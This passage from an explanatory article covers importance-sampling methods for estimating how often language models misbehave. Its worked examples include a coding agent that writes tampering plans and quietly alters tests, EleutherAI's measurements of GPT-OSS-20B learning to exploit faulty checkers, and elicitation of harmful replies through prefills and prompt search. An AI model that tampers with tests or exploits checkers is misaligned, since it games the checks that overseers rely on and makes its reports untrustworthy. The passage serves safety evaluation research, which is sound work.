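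The ratio w is the importance weight. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to estimate how often models give harmful replies. The estimate is right on average if the source can produce everything the tested model can (the coverage condition). Strictly, the source needs to cover only the contexts that the behaviour can follow.

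The coding agent writes a tampering plan once in 1,000 runs. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 planted runs if a source writes tampering plans half the time and repair plans the other half.

| Planted plan | Runs | Cases of tampering | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper | 500 | 300 | 0.002 | 0.6 |
| Repair | 500 | 1 | 1.998 | 2.0 |

The weighted cases add up to 2.6 in 1,000, which is the natural rate of 0.26%. But most of that total comes from a kind of case that is expected to occur only once. There is a 37% chance that it doesn't occur at all, and the estimate then drops to about 0.06%. An estimate of the overall rate from 1,000 ordinary runs would be more precise.

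Planting does help with the rarer route. With 500 planted tampering plans, the evaluator can measure the 60% rate to within about 4 percentage points. If they also know p(tamper), they can calculate the contribution of tampering plans to within about 7% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need more than a million runs for the same precision.

If the source wrote only tampering plans, the coverage condition would fail. The estimate would settle at 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.06% no matter how many runs the evaluator added, and would leave out the other three quarters of the tampering.

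Weighting also handles oddly worded plans. By the same-tokens argument, each run measures r(z) correctly for its exact string. A clumsy plan that makes the agent suspicious gets a low weight because the agent would seldom write it. The evaluator therefore doesn't need a threshold.

### Why the source's probabilities matter

Suppose the model would write each of two plans once in a million runs, while the source writes the first once in 1,000 runs and the second once in a million. The first plan will turn up in the test 1,000 times as often as the second, so each appearance of it should count for a thousandth as much. We can't work this out from the model's likelihoods alone, because they are the same for both plans.

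The source probability must also account for any selection after sampling. When EleutherAI took reasoning from its related donor, it kept only attempts in which the donor had exploited the checker. The correct q is then the donor's probability of writing the passage given that it went on to exploit the checker. On a subset of problems, this correction was a factor of 0.78 to 1.24, so EleutherAI ignored it.

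For replayed conversations, q is often unavailable because the source model may be closed or deleted. A handwritten text has no known q, but the evaluator can set q to 1 by treating the text as coming from a source that always writes it. The weighted estimate is then p(z) × r(z), the part of the natural rate that comes from this text.

### A lower bound from one text

Every term in Σ p(z) r(z) is zero or positive, so any single term is a lower bound on the whole:

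natural rate ≥ p(z) × r(z)

The related donor's five-word passages had an average log-probability of −15.8 and led to exploits 4.1% of the time:

exp(−15.8) × 0.041 = 1.37 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.041 = 5.6 × 10⁻⁹

This is about 5.6 in a billion. Both inputs are averages over many passages, so the result indicates the scale of such a bound, not its exact value for any one problem. The measured exploit rate was about 50,000 times higher.

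Longer passages give much weaker bounds. The donor's 100-word passages led to exploits 18.6% of the time, but their average log-probability of −145.9 puts the bound near 10⁻⁶⁴. The best bound usually comes from the shortest text that still leads to the behaviour.

An evaluator can add up the bounds for several texts if none of them is the beginning of another. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) automate this by searching through the replies a model could write. They define harm so that a reply that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so each harmful beginning has r = 1 and adds its full probability to the bound. The search favours beginnings that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful replies. If these criteria guide the search poorly, the bound is weaker but still valid.

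In one test, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any reply that named one of three acids as harmful. The model sampled at temperature 1 from its ten most probable tokens. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, giving a 95% interval from zero to about 5%. The search gave a lower bound of 4 in 10 million. This proves that the model can produce such a reply, but leaves the rate uncertain by about five orders of magnitude.

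A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe, because a tiny bound may mean either that the behaviour is rare or that the evaluator chose texts the model is very unlikely to write.

### Effective sample size

When a few weights are much larger than the rest, most of the runs hardly affect the result. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of equally weighted runs:

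effective sample size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

A hundred equal weights give an effective sample size of 100. One weight of 100 and 99 weights of 0.01 give about 1.

For large samples, the effective sample size is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) links this mean to the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, and shows that estimates are accurate when n is much larger than the mean squared weight.

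Consider the writer who used the model's four words with the probabilities reversed. For one token, the mean squared weight is

0.44² ÷ 0.08 + 0.33² ÷ 0.15 + 0.15² ÷ 0.33 + 0.08² ÷ 0.44 = 3.2

If the same probabilities apply at every position, the means multiply. For ten tokens the product is about 120,000, so it would take about 120,000 planted texts to give as much information as one text the model wrote itself.

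### How many texts an estimate needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that this calculation usually asks for more texts than necessary. They prove that the number needed is roughly

n ≈ exp(D(p ‖ q))

as long as the logarithm of the weight doesn't vary too much among the model's own texts. The divergence here has p first, so it is the average of ln p − ln q over text that the tested model writes.

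The number of draws needed grows exponentially with D because a typical text by the model has a weight of about exp(D), meaning the source produces it about exp(D) times less often than the model does. With far fewer than exp(D) draws, the evaluator probably won't see any of the texts that matter most. For the reversed writer, D is 0.76 nats per token.

| Tokens | Divergence (nats) | Texts needed, roughly |
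|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 2 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 1,900 |
| 20 | 15.1 | 3.7 million |
| 50 | 37.8 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The requirement can be less severe for a rare behaviour. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence then compares the source with the model's own text only in the runs where the behaviour occurs. A source that mostly produces tampering may generate text very unlike the agent's usual text but similar to what the agent writes when it tampers.

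The threshold is exp(D) texts, but a dependable estimate takes more. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the guarantee that, with exp(D + t) texts, the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4) plus a term for unusually large weights. Reducing the first term to 5% takes t = 12, or about 160,000 times the threshold number of texts. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their bounds may be loose, so the real requirement could be much lower.

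### Checks that can miss a failure

The usual standard error is a poor guide to whether a weighted estimate has converged, because the observed weights vary little until the sample includes texts with large weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis demonstrate this by estimating a quantity whose true value is 1, using draws from 100 tosses of a fair coin, weighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even when the actual error was large.

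They suggest computing the largest weight's share of the total and averaging it over repeated samples. If the average is above, say, 1%, the estimate needs more texts. A small average is encouraging, but they also construct a case in which the check fails because the one heavily weighted value has not yet appeared.

The source that writes only tampering plans has the same problem. In 1,000 runs, every weight is 0.001, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible, and the largest share is 0.1%. The average weight should be 1 when the source covers everything the model writes, so an average of 0.001 shows that some contexts are missing. But any source built to produce a rare behaviour will have a low average weight, and the evaluator still can't tell whether the missing contexts lead to the behaviour.

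Small scoring errors also add up across tokens. A consistent error of 0.01 nats per token changes the weight of a 300-token text by a factor of e³, or about 20. The evaluator therefore has to compute p and q with the temperature and filters each model used.

The collapse can be severe in agent runs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tried to rank agents using only recorded runs by a different agent. The tasks included shopping on a simulated website and answering questions that took several searches. The logarithms of the weights reached magnitudes of 18 to 35 nats. In five of six comparisons, plain importance sampling ranked the agents in roughly the reverse of the correct order, with an average rank correlation of −0.61. Most comparisons covered only five versions of an agent, so the individual correlations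 are noisy. The method performed this poorly even though it had the source agent's true probabilities, which an outside evaluator would often lack.

### What goes wrong when the weights are tamed

Researchers have several ways to make the weights less extreme, and each one changes what the estimate measures.

Truncation replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. This makes the estimate too low on average, so a truncated estimate still works as a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

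Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

self-normalised estimate = Σ w h ÷ Σ w

The self-normalised estimate always lies between 0 and 1, and any constant factor in the weights cancels. With full coverage, its bias disappears as the sample grows, but the bias can be extreme when there are too few texts. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe an event that is uncommon in the target distribution, but every text in a small sample almost certainly belongs to it, which makes the estimate exactly 1. In the agent comparisons, self-normalisation often gave a single run nearly all the weight, so the estimate was nearly equal to that run's result.

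Length-normalised weights use the average ratio per token:

w = (p(z) ÷ q(z))^(1 ÷ number of tokens)

This keeps the weights close to 1 but removes most of the correction. The table shows the values each method gives for the coding agent with a very large sample, 100-token plans and a cap of 1. The true rate is 0.26%.

| Method | Half tampering plans, half repair plans | Tampering plans only |
|---|---|---|
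| No weights | 30% | 60% |
| Plain weights | 0.26% | 0.06% |
| Truncated | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| Self-normalised | 0.26% | 60% |
| Length-normalised | 28% | 56% |

When the sample contains only tampering plans, self-normalisation returns the forced rate because equal weights cancel. The calculation therefore loses the information that the agent rarely writes such plans. Length normalisation fails with either source, and more runs don't help.

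### Estimated and measured exploit rates

EleutherAI compared weighted estimates with direct counts as GPT-OSS-20B learned to exploit faulty checkers. The estimates below use passages from the related donor, the most natural of EleutherAI's three sources. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Checkpoint | Weighted estimate | Measured rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 97,000 times too low |
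| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 times too high |

Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. EleutherAI explains that the early estimates typically depended on one to ten successful exploits with very different weights. The last three estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability but can happen with a plain weighted average when a few of its weights are very large.

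The estimates became roughly right only when exploits were common enough to count directly. They were worst when exploits were rare, which is when an evaluator would want them.

The early errors arose mainly because the planted passages raised the idea of an exploit at once, whereas most early natural exploits followed ordinary reasoning and looked accidental. Even at checkpoint 44, when 83% of exploits followed reasoning that used words such as "exploit" or "cheat", the first such word typically appeared 41% of the way through the reasoning. The coverage condition technically held, because the donor could have written the ordinary reasoning too, but the sample contained almost none of it, as with the missing repair plans in the coding example.

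Four exploit types provide some support for this explanation. They were generally more complicated, so the model was less likely to find them by accident, and none appeared in the direct counts before checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, the weighted estimate for these types was 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ and the measured rate was 9.9 × 10⁻⁴. However, EleutherAI notes that the estimates for the other types were also converging around then.

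### Predicting which exploits will emerge

A biased estimate can still show a rising rate if the bias stays fairly steady. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the first few estimates and tested whether its slope predicted that a model would eventually use that type in more than 10% of attempts.

The table gives the AUROC of these predictions, where random guessing scores 0.5. The early predictions used checkpoints up to about 5, and the later ones used checkpoints up to about 14.

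| Basis of the prediction | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimate, related donor | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Weighted estimate, unrelated donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Weighted estimate, Claude's text | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of sample exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The last row shows the risk of using likelihood alone. EleutherAI scored examples of exploit code placed straight after the question, without any reasoning. Whether this code became increasingly probable under the model did not predict whether the model would learn the exploit. The weighted estimates used the model's behaviour after each passage as well as likelihood, and they worked well only when the passages came from a closely related model.

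The perfect score comes from 16 cases, six in which the exploit emerged and ten in which it didn't. Eight of the ten negatives came from a model trained on ordinary coding and mathematics, and only two from one trained on exploits. The test therefore mostly required telling the two models apart, which EleutherAI considers much easier than predicting what will emerge during a single reinforcement learning run. The exploit-trained model also learned from examples of exploits, so its progress was smoother than it would be if it had to discover them by trial and error.

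### Keeping the source close to the model

Angell and colleagues got much better estimates by building the source from the tested model itself. They changed the model's internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse, then sampled replies to 313 harmful requests. With 1,000 weighted samples per request, their estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

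Two adjustments kept the weights from growing too large. The first mixed some of the tested model's distribution into the source at every token. This guarantees coverage and limits the weight at each token, but, as with a ratio cap, the limits multiply over a long text. The second had the unsafe version write only the first few tokens and the tested model write the rest. Those later tokens have the same probability under the source and the tested model, so they don't affect the weight.

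A prefill has the same structure, because the source writes the beginning and the tested model writes the rest. Evaluators who want usable weights should therefore keep prefills short and sample them from a slightly altered copy of the tested model. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that sample a model's rare behaviours, also found that when divergence was high, mixing the sampler with the original model within each response greatly reduced it.

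These results cover single replies from fairly small models without reasoning. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful replies, so the comparison can't show how accurate the lowest estimates are. For example, their estimate for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was 5 in a trillion on one request and 1.5 in 1,000 on the most harmful of 25 paraphrases. Wording clearly can matter a great deal, but an underestimate like EleutherAI's could explain part of that difference.

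### Other ways to estimate rare behaviour

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a given token would be a model's top prediction on inputs drawn at random from a known distribution. Their models had one to four layers, and the rates ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. One group of methods used importance sampling, with gradients to find inputs that made the token more likely and importance weights to correct the estimate. Another extrapolated from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. Importance sampling worked best, but their problem was simpler, since a single token is much easier to target than a long plan that ends in sabotage. The randomness was also in the input rather than in what the model wrote. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops the activation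 approach by estimating how much probability lies in the region of activation space that produces the rare event.

Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, uses a lower bound to search for prompts that cause rare behaviour. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, its propensity bound covers both how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a plain-language description. Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts that raise the bound, and the agents found ordinary-seeming prompts after which models encouraged self-harm. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce explains that direct sampling gives too sparse a signal for this training, so it samples from a separate proposal model.

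A simple bound of this kind follows from the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. If every text from a source q shows the behaviour, then

natural rate ≥ exp(−D(q ‖ p))

Averaging ln q − ln p over the source's texts estimates the divergence, and this average is far more stable than an average of the weights. A divergence of 10 nats gives a lower bound of about 5 in 100,000 on the probability that the tested model produces the behaviour. The bound becomes very loose if the source phrases the behaviour differently from the tested model.

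An evaluator can also extrapolate from models in which the behaviour is common, for example by mixing the tested model's predictions with those of a less safe version in different proportions. If the behaviour occurs in 10% of runs with a 50% share of the unsafe model, 1% with a 30% share and 0.1% with a 10% share, extending a straight line through the logarithms of these rates to a 0% share gives about 0.03% for the tested model alone. This needs no weights, but it assumes that the line stays straight and that both models misbehave in the same way. If the unsafe version deletes tests and the tested model quietly changes their expected answers, the trend will mostly reflect deletion and miss the changes.

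Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over requests instead. They estimate the chance of the behaviour for each request in a test set, then use the largest of these to forecast the risk over many more requests. Because estimating the chances took a lot of compute, they used the probability of one fixed harmful reply as a stand-in. This stand-in has the same weakness as a bound from one text.

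*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids foreign text by sampling only from the tested model. It devotes more of the sampling budget to beginnings that seem likely to lead to the rare event. In the simplest version of this idea, an evaluator could run ten continuations from a promising beginning and count each as a tenth of a run. Every token is on-policy, so neither odd wording nor an unknown q is a problem. However, the method needs a score to identify promising beginnings, and it could miss misconduct that begins with ordinary reasoning.

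### When to use weights

| What the evaluator has | What the results can support |
|---|---|
| Many short texts from a close relative of the tested model, with both models' probabilities | A weighted estimate of the natural rate |
| One or a few handwritten texts, with the tested model's probabilities | A lower bound |
| The same source and passages at several training checkpoints | A trend |
| Long replays from a different model | The forced rate, with a separate estimate of how often the situation arises |

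For the first row, the number of texts limits how different the source can be. With 1,000 texts, the total divergence has to stay below ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, preferably well below. At 0.1 nats per token, that allows at most 69 tokens. A million texts raise the limit only to 13.8 nats.

The evaluator should test the method on a behaviour common enough to count directly. If the reweighted estimate disagrees with the count, that is a good reason to abandon the weights. Agreement is weaker evidence for keeping them, because EleutherAI's estimates were roughly right only for common exploits.

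Trends in the weighted estimate across checkpoints can also mislead. If training makes a model's reasoning terser, wordy planted passages become less likely, and the estimate falls even if the model misbehaves as often as before. Scoring harmless passages from the same source at each checkpoint would help reveal such a shift in style.

For long texts, the evaluator can apply weights to decisions instead of exact strings. In the coding example, suppose that sampling shows a tampering plan in 0.1% of runs and that handwritten tampering plans lead to tampering 20% of the time:

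0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.002 = 0.0022

These weights don't collapse with length, because they depend only on how often the agent chooses each kind of plan. But they no longer correct for differences in wording. When the agent words the plans itself, it carries out 60% of its tampering plans, so the true overall rate of tampering is 0.0026. The error is small here only because most of the tampering follows repair plans. For tampering that follows tampering plans, the estimate is a third of the true rate.
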